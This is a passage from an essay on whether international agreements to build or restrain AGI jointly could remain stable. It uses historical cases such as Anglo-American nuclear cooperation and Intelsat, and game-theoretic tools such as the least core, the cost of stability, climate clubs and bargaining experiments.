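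Congress was meanwhile preparing a law on atomic energy. Senator Brien McMahon's bill at first allowed some international exchange of scientific information, as Brown explains in *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*. By the time Truman signed it in August 1946, passing on restricted data was punishable by death, even if the data concerned civilian uses.

Britain still had one thing the US needed, which was uranium ore. Under a temporary arrangement of July 1946, the two countries split new ore equally, and Britain stockpiled far more than it could use while the American programme ran short. The US reopened talks in November 1947. Under the settlement of January 1948, the US got most of the ore, and Britain got an exchange of information in nine agreed areas. Arneson admits that the US restricted this exchange more than Britain would have liked. Britain tested its own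 bomb in 1952, and close cooperation on weapons returned only with an agreement in 1958.

This looks a lot like the promise of 70, but the stronger American position wasn't the only cause. American officials worried about putting plutonium plants in a country so exposed to attack, and feared that a new secret deal would damage United Nations talks on international control of atomic energy. The promise itself was also vague. A joint AGI treaty could at least be clearer, and Congress could approve it in advance, although a later Congress could still change the law.

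### Intelsat

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes a partnership that lasted much longer. In August 1964 the US, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries set up Intelsat to own and run a worldwide system of communications satellites. The US started with 60.1% of the votes and couldn't fall below 50.5%. (The other rules fit a starting share closer to 61%, because new members could take up to 17% of the votes, diluting everyone else, and 83% of 61% is 50.6%.) Important decisions needed the US and at least another 12.5% of the votes, although for some decisions this fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement.

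The US could have built a satellite communications system alone. Its satellite company, COMSAT, had raised $200 million from investors and ordered Intelsat's first satellite before the Intelsat agreement existed. The Europeans considered threatening to build a rival, but realised that their technology wasn't good enough. The US chose a joint system mainly because it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, and a network imposed on other countries wouldn't have provided one.

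Both sides expected the American lead to shrink. The US therefore accepted a promise to renegotiate in return for favourable terms at the start, and tried to make the interim period as long as possible. The permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, capped the US at 40% of the votes, began moving management away from COMSAT and made it easier for countries to set up regional systems. The US stayed, and Intelsat remained an intergovernmental body until it was privatised in 2001.

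The US also never had a solo option worth nearly as much as the whole network, because an international call needs a ground station at the other end. From 1965, members could use the satellites and get returns on their capital as the system grew, so the US never owed them a large sum that it could save by leaving.

Two cases can't show how likely an AGI bargain is to last. Both involve the same leader, and they differ in much more than whether its solo option improved or worsened, since one partnership built a secret weapon and the other sold telephone capacity. They do weaken the claims that a dominant US would never share a strategic technology, or that it would keep sharing because it had promised to. Forethought notes that a US whose dominance was growing might refuse the trade it made in 1964, and leaves open whether anyone could enforce commitments on a member with a decisive advantage.

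A bargain over AGI could be harder to sustain than either case in one respect, because the allies' leverage over chips could run out before the US had finished AGI. Britain could still bargain in 1947 because the American atomic programme kept needing new uranium.

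## What can be done when no division satisfies every group?

Some games with an empty core come much closer to having a stable division than others. Game theorists measure the gap in two ways. They can find the smallest fixed penalty on any coalition that leaves that would make some division stable. The divisions that are stable at that penalty form the least core. They can also find the smallest payment that an outsider would have to add to the joint project, on condition that everyone stays, to make some division stable. Bachrach, Elkind and colleagues (2009) call this payment the cost of stability in *The Cost of Stability in Coalitional Games*.

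The penalty is the smallest ε for which some division of v(N) gives every departing coalition S at least v(S) − ε. The subsidy is the smallest Δ for which some division of v(N) + Δ gives every coalition S at least v(S).

In the four-state game where the joint project is worth 100 and L could make 80 alone, a penalty of 3 on any group that leaves, or a subsidy of 4.5 to the joint project, would be enough for some division to satisfy every group. The numbers in this section's games are made up.

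| Coalition | What it could make by leaving | What it gets with a penalty of 3 | What it gets with a subsidy of 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| L, A and B | 99 | 96 | 99 |
| L, C and one of A or B | 95 | 92 | 95 |
| C with A or B | 15 | 12 | 15 |

With the penalty, L gets 80, A and B get 8 each, and C gets 4. With the subsidy, L still gets 80, A and B get 9.5 each, and C gets 5.5.

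Both numbers come from the coalitions LAB, LBC and AC. Every state belongs to exactly two of them, so the three coalitions' payoffs always add up to twice the total, or 200. But what they could make if each left on its own adds up to 99 + 95 + 15 = 209, which is 9 more. A penalty reduces what each of the three could make by leaving, so it has to be at least 9/3 = 3. Each unit of subsidy counts twice, because the state that receives it is in two of the coalitions, so the subsidy has to be at least 9/2 = 4.5.

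This game comes much closer to having a division that satisfies every group than the majority game, where any two of three states could make the full 100. There the penalty would have to be 33 and the subsidy 50. Bachrach and colleagues show that if any m of n equal states can do the whole job, the subsidy is n/m − 1 times the project's worth. With ten states, any six of which would be enough, an outsider would have to add two thirds of the project's worth. They also prove that in a superadditive game the subsidy never exceeds √n − 1 times the project's worth, and that some large games come close to this limit.

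The same calculation applies when people share a cost instead of a gain. *Algorithmic Solutions for Maximizing Shareable Costs* (2023) examines how much of a bill a group can charge its members before some of them would do better paying for themselves. When the core is empty, the part left unpaid is the cost of stability. *Linear Production Games with Non-transferable Utilities* (2025) covers how to apply penalties and subsidies when players can't transfer payoff to each other, which matters if states want security more than money. In that case, the penalty is subtracted from each member's own payoff instead of the coalition's total.

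### Penalties on the leader and on the followers

The least core assumes the same penalty for every group that leaves. In practice, the followers might be able to punish the leader but not each other, or the leader might be able to punish the followers. Such differences would change the size of the penalty and who gains from it.

| Departures that carry a penalty | Smallest penalty that works | L | A | B | C |
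|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 3 | 80 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| any group that includes L | 4.5 | 75.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| any group without L | 9 | 89 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| L leaving alone | none | – | – | – | – |

When the penalty falls on groups that include L, the followers get the same shares as with the subsidy, but the money comes out of L's share. When it falls only on the followers, L gets 89. A stable division exists in both cases, so we can infer little from its existence about whether the followers would like it.

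The last row shows that punishing L only for leaving alone achieves nothing. This is surprising, since L's solo option emptied the core, but L could also leave with C and one of the others and make 95. The penalty therefore has to apply whichever group L joins.

Someone also has to impose the penalty. If L, A and B leave together, only C is left to punish them, and C is the state they need least. States could get around this by depositing money or chips with a neutral party when they join and forfeiting them if they leave. However, a deposit only binds states that have already signed. L, A and B could refuse to sign the four-state treaty, sign one of their own and forfeit nothing. Preventing that requires a penalty for any state outside the four-state treaty, whether or not it was ever a member.

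### Nordhaus's climate club

In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus proposed a penalty of this kind for climate policy. Member countries would agree on a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on everything they import from non-members. The tariff wouldn't depend on how much carbon went into the goods, because its purpose is to get countries to join.

Nordhaus tested the idea on a model with 15 regions, four carbon prices and eleven tariffs from 0 to 10%. He counted a club as stable only if no group of regions could gain by joining or leaving together. Without a tariff, no region joined. With a carbon price of $25 a tonne, a tariff of about 2 or 3% brought in every region. At $50, the club needed a tariff of about 5% to get nearly all the possible gains. At $100, some regions stayed out even with a tariff of 10%.

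For the US, for example, most of the incentive to join comes from being able to charge tariffs on outsiders rather than from avoiding them. If the carbon price is $25 and all the other rich countries have joined, the US would be $8.2 billion a year better off outside when there are no tariffs, but $44.1 billion a year better off inside when there is a 4% tariff. The tariffs would cost it $15.6 billion if it stayed out, but it would gain $36.7 billion by joining and charging them on the remaining outsiders.

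Nordhaus thinks members would carry out the threat of a tariff on outsiders because a small tariff can benefit the country that charges it, as foreign sellers absorb part of the cost. Dissolving a whole treaty to punish one country hurts every country that does the punishing. But Nordhaus assumes in his model that outsiders never retaliate, and he wants changes to trade law that would forbid them to. Governments might retaliate anyway, especially against a small club.

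The club also bans payments between members, which conflicts with the Chander–Tulkens approach. Nordhaus argues that if members can divide the gains however they like, some majority can always vote itself a larger share. That is true if a majority can impose a new division on the rest, as in the majority game, but not every treaty allows this. In the Chander–Tulkens model, each state controls its own emissions, so a majority can't take the gains from the others.

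The results at a carbon price of $100 are the most relevant to AGI. Members' costs rise steeply with the carbon price, while the loss from the tariff stays the same, so at some point countries prefer to pay the tariff. Similarly, the value to a leader of building AGI alone could grow until it exceeds the loss from a tariff. In the US example, trade adds $52 billion a year to the incentive to join, which is less than a tenth of what five US companies may spend on AI in 2026.

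Nordhaus also warns that a catastrophic threshold, which the model leaves out, could make a club unstable. Several different groups of countries might be able to keep emissions below the threshold, so a club could survive one departure but not several countries joining and leaving at once. An AI catastrophe might well involve such a threshold.

### Trade restrictions on AI

One proposal for middle powers, meaning countries that have some influence but couldn't win the race themselves, would use similar pressure to stop anyone from building superintelligence. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and imports of AI services from them. As a country moved closer to superintelligence, they would escalate to sanctions, embargoes and eventually complete economic isolation. In extreme cases they would claim a right to use force in self-defence. The agreement would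 start once its members had at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population.

Unlike Nordhaus's tariff, the proposal's penalties would also hurt the members. A country that stopped importing American AI services would lose access to many of the best models. To make the threat believable, the proposal would set out in advance which actions trigger which penalties, and all members would act together so that no single country takes the whole of any retaliation. It acknowledges that economic isolation might not be enough once a superpower thought superintelligence was within reach.

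*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) would instead put the US and China in charge. The two countries would stop large training runs and offer security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses to persuade other countries to join. Countries that refused could face sanctions, and the coalition would disrupt their projects if necessary.

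Here the strong states penalise the weak ones, which costs the strong states much less. Few countries could do without American and Chinese trade, and neither leader would lose much by cutting off a small holdout. But this arrangement does little to keep the US and China in. If the US left, China could punish it, but that would mean a confrontation between the two strongest states. Scher and colleagues rely mainly on both governments' fear of superintelligence, and they accept that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist yet.

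### Would the followers carry out the threat?

Suppose L leaves, and the followers could impose an embargo under which L would lose 10 and they would lose 3. L has already left, so they would impose it only if they gained at least 3 from it in some other way.

The followers might carry out an embargo on AI chips because, unlike most sanctions, it could benefit the states that impose it. Slowing L down would give the followers' own programme more time, and a slower leader might also be less likely to cause an accident. If those benefits were worth 5 to the followers, they would impose the embargo without having promised to, and L should expect it. A follower with no programme of its own would gain much less from the delay than one that was close behind.

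The leader's threats are easier to believe than a follower's. If the leader refused a follower access to AGI, the leader might lose one customer, while the follower could lose most of the technology's benefit. However, the leader wouldn't want to cut off a follower that made something the leader needed.

*The Closing Window* (2026) gives a more general reason to believe threats of enforcement. Deterrence requires states to expect that others will detect violations and respond, and leaders might be unwilling to go as far as military force. But the paper suggests that leaders worried enough to stop their own AI development would probably also be worried enough to enforce the agreement. That seems reasonable for a treaty on restraint, but the argument is weaker for a joint project, because some members might have joined for a share of the profits. They would have little reason to risk a trade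 war, let alone military conflict, to stop a partner from leaving.

### Could threats speed up the race?

A threat can also make the leader move faster. Suppose the followers announce an embargo that will be ready in a year, and offer L the 75.5 that would then be stable. L can still make 80 if it leaves before the embargo is ready, so the announcement gives it a reason to leave now. Even if L stays, it would give up as much as 4.5 to protect itself, for example by stockpiling chips or building its own factories, which would also make it better able to finish alone.

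L might instead hide what it is doing. If the followers had only an even chance of detecting a secret programme in time, they would have to threaten a loss of 9 instead of 4.5 to lower L's expected payoff by the same amount. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) discusses this problem for a regime in which states threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects. It suggests that states might need to agree early on to avoid secrecy, perhaps by tracking all AI chips or banning data centres in bunkers and on submarines. Otherwise, they may not be able to trust that other states have no hidden programmes.

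According to *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a growing American lead may tempt adversaries into a preventive conflict. Katzke and Futerman likewise argue that racing could provoke a war. The prospect of war could also speed up the race, because the US might try to finish building AGI before its adversaries were ready, and its haste would make their fears more reasonable.

There is little direct evidence about how strong these effects would be. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites conflicting views on whether states could deter each other's superintelligence projects, and concludes that the effects of AGI and superintelligence on international relations are very hard to predict. Given the timing argument, a penalty is probably safest if it is in place before the leader can finish alone. The leader is also less likely to feel targeted if the penalty applies to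 every state that stays out.

### Making the whole project worth more

Anything that raised the value of the four-state project from 100 to 104.5 would cover the cost of stability without an outsider's payment, as long as no smaller group got the benefit.

Most improvements don't meet that condition. If a better chip design raised every coalition's worth by 10%, the game would need a subsidy of 4.95 instead of 4.5. If an improvement helped L, A and B just as much without C, it would have to be worth 9 instead of 4.5, because it would also increase what those three could make by leaving.

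Safety is the most promising benefit that only the full group could get. As shown earlier, the danger of a rushed race can stabilise a version of the majority game if the states fear a catastrophe enough. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the US and China both paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Getting the last country to join could therefore be worth far more to the others than anything it would add to an AGI programme.

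A cash subsidy is harder to imagine. Bachrach and colleagues assume an authority that wants the players to cooperate and can afford to pay them. If AGI were worth $10 trillion, 4.5% of it would be $450 billion, and the countries outside the project would be unlikely to raise that much. The members would also have an incentive to exaggerate what they could do alone, because that would increase the subsidy.

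### Settling for a smaller group

If no agreement can keep every state in the project, some of them could go ahead without the rest. Whether this counts as stable depends on which break-aways are possible.

The weaker test described earlier only requires that a group's own members have no reason to leave. A club of L, A and B passes if it gives L at least 80 of the 99 they can make together. A and B then share the rest, at most 19, and they could make nothing alone or as a pair.

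Bachrach and colleagues define a stricter test, the coalition structure core (CS-core). The states form separate coalitions, and each coalition divides its own worth among its members. The outcome is in the CS-core if no group of states, even one drawn from different coalitions, could make more on its own than its members are getting in total.

The club of three fails this test. Suppose it gives L 80 and A and B 9.5 each. C has nothing, so it can offer A 10 to leave and join it, and keep 5. L would then get 80 alone, and B would get nothing. L and B could then offer A 11 to come back, leaving 80.5 for L and 7.5 for B. C could reply by offering B 8, and so on.

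If a superadditive game has an empty core, splitting the states into separate coalitions does not help, because the CS-core is empty too. In such a game, separate coalitions can never make more in total than the whole set could make together, v(N). The CS-core also requires the states' shares to add up to at least v(N). Any division in the CS-core would therefore add up to exactly v(N) and would already be in the core.

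Splitting into smaller groups is a solution when the game isn't superadditive. In the earlier example where the joint project was worth less than two separate programmes, running the two side by side passes both tests.

Another option is to pay an outsider not to tempt a club's members away. In the four-state game, the club of L, A and B becomes stable if L gets 80, A and B get 9.5 each, and someone gives C 5.5 to stay out. The club can't fund this payment itself, because its members' shares use up all of its 99. The payment is also more than the 4.5 that would stabilise the full project.

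In Nordhaus's simulations, 6 of the 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff had no stable club. With a price of $50 and a tariff of 2%, membership cycled among a few groups, with an average of 2.9 regions. But cooperation never collapsed completely, because when one group broke up, another of about the same size replaced it.

### Experiments with an empty core

Two laboratory studies tested what people do in such games. The larger one, *The Core and the Equal Division Core* (Shinoda and Funaki, 2025), had students in Tokyo bargain in groups of three. Each group had five minutes, and anyone could make an offer at any time. An agreement became final once everyone it included had accepted.

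All three players together could share 120 points, pairs could share different amounts, and a player left alone got nothing. There were ten games, five of them with an empty core, and 120 groups played each one. (The subsidies in the table follow from the amounts the pairs could make.)

| What pairs AB, AC and BC could make | Subsidy needed for a stable division | Groups in which all three agreed |
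|---|---|---|
| 120, 100, 90 | 35 | 19 |
| 120, 100, 70 | 25 | 12 |
| 120, 100, 50 | 15 | 11 |
| 120, 100, 30 | 5 | 14 |
| 100, 90, 70 | 10 | 26 |
| 100, 90, 50 | 0 | 31 |
| 100, 90, 30 | 0 | 31 |
| 90, 70, 50 | 0 | 63 |
| 90, 70, 30 | 0 | 51 |
| 70, 50, 30 | 0 | 109 |

All three players agreed in 82 of 600 cases (14%) when the core was empty, and in 285 of 600 (48%) when it wasn't. But Shinoda and Funaki point out that in the first four games A and B could make 120 without C, so they had nothing to gain from including it. This may explain the low rate of agreement, rather than the empty core.

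The fifth and sixth games make a better comparison because they differ only in what B and C could make together. The sixth has exactly one stable division. Three-way agreements rose from 26 in the fifth game to 31 in the sixth, a difference small enough to be chance, and only one of those 31 groups chose the stable division. Three-way agreements became common only in the last three games, where the pairs had much less to gain by leaving.

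The cost of stability didn't predict three-way agreements well among the five games with an empty core either. The game that needed the largest subsidy had more of these agreements than the game that needed the smallest.

When all three agreed despite an empty core, they usually ignored their differences in strength. They split the points equally in 42 of the 82 cases. A and B left C out far more often, in 335 of the 600 cases.

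B and C seldom teamed up with each other. They competed to be A's partner and often offered A so much that they would have done better by splitting the proceeds of their own deal. Of the 157 agreements between A and C that a rival pair could have beaten with an equal split, B and C could have beaten 145. Followers in an AGI negotiation could make the same mistake if each concentrated on getting a deal with the leader.

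In *Equal division among the few*, Funaki, Sol and Willinger (2021) used a game with three equal players. All three could share 300 points, or any two could share 260 without the third, so a division that no pair would gain by leaving would have needed a subsidy of 90 points. The computer chose who made each offer, and the players bargained for 20 rounds with changing partners. Pairs formed in 86% of 720 cases, usually with an equal split, and became more common with experience. In another version, every player had 100 extra points whatever happened, even if left out of a pair. This didn't change the players' strategic position, but the share of pairs rose from 78% to 95%. People may find it easier to exclude someone who won't be left with nothing.

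Neither experiment produced endless bargaining. Only one of the 720 cases in the second study ended without an agreement, and few did in the first. However, the rules ended each round as soon as a deal was complete, so C couldn't tempt A away from B afterwards. States, by contrast, could keep making new offers for years.

The procedure also made a large difference. Shinoda and Funaki found that all three players agreed more often when they could chat openly, especially if they stayed in the same group for every round. They also report that Nash and colleagues used the same ten games in 2012 but had each group elect one player to divide the points, and the others couldn't refuse the result. Nearly all of those groups stayed together, including in the games with an empty core. Sovereign states probably wouldn't give anyone that much power over AGI, but they would talk openly and keep meeting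 the same partners.

Fairness also seems to reduce the advantage of stronger players. Lu and Stancsics (2024), in *Characterizing Multiplayer Free-Form Bargaining*, found that stronger players earned more only when they could credibly threaten to exclude a weaker one, and even then the payoffs were more equal than theory predicted.

An empty core therefore doesn't reliably predict that talks will collapse. When the core was empty in these experiments, two players usually made a deal and left out the third, and much the same happened when the core had only one or a few stable divisions. The students were playing for about $13 each and nobody could earn more by going alone, so the percentages don't carry over to a leader that could make 80 out of 100. The excluded student also could do nothing more, whereas an excluded state could start a rival AGI programme or join someone else's. How an AGI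 negotiation would end depends on which state would be left out and what it would do next.
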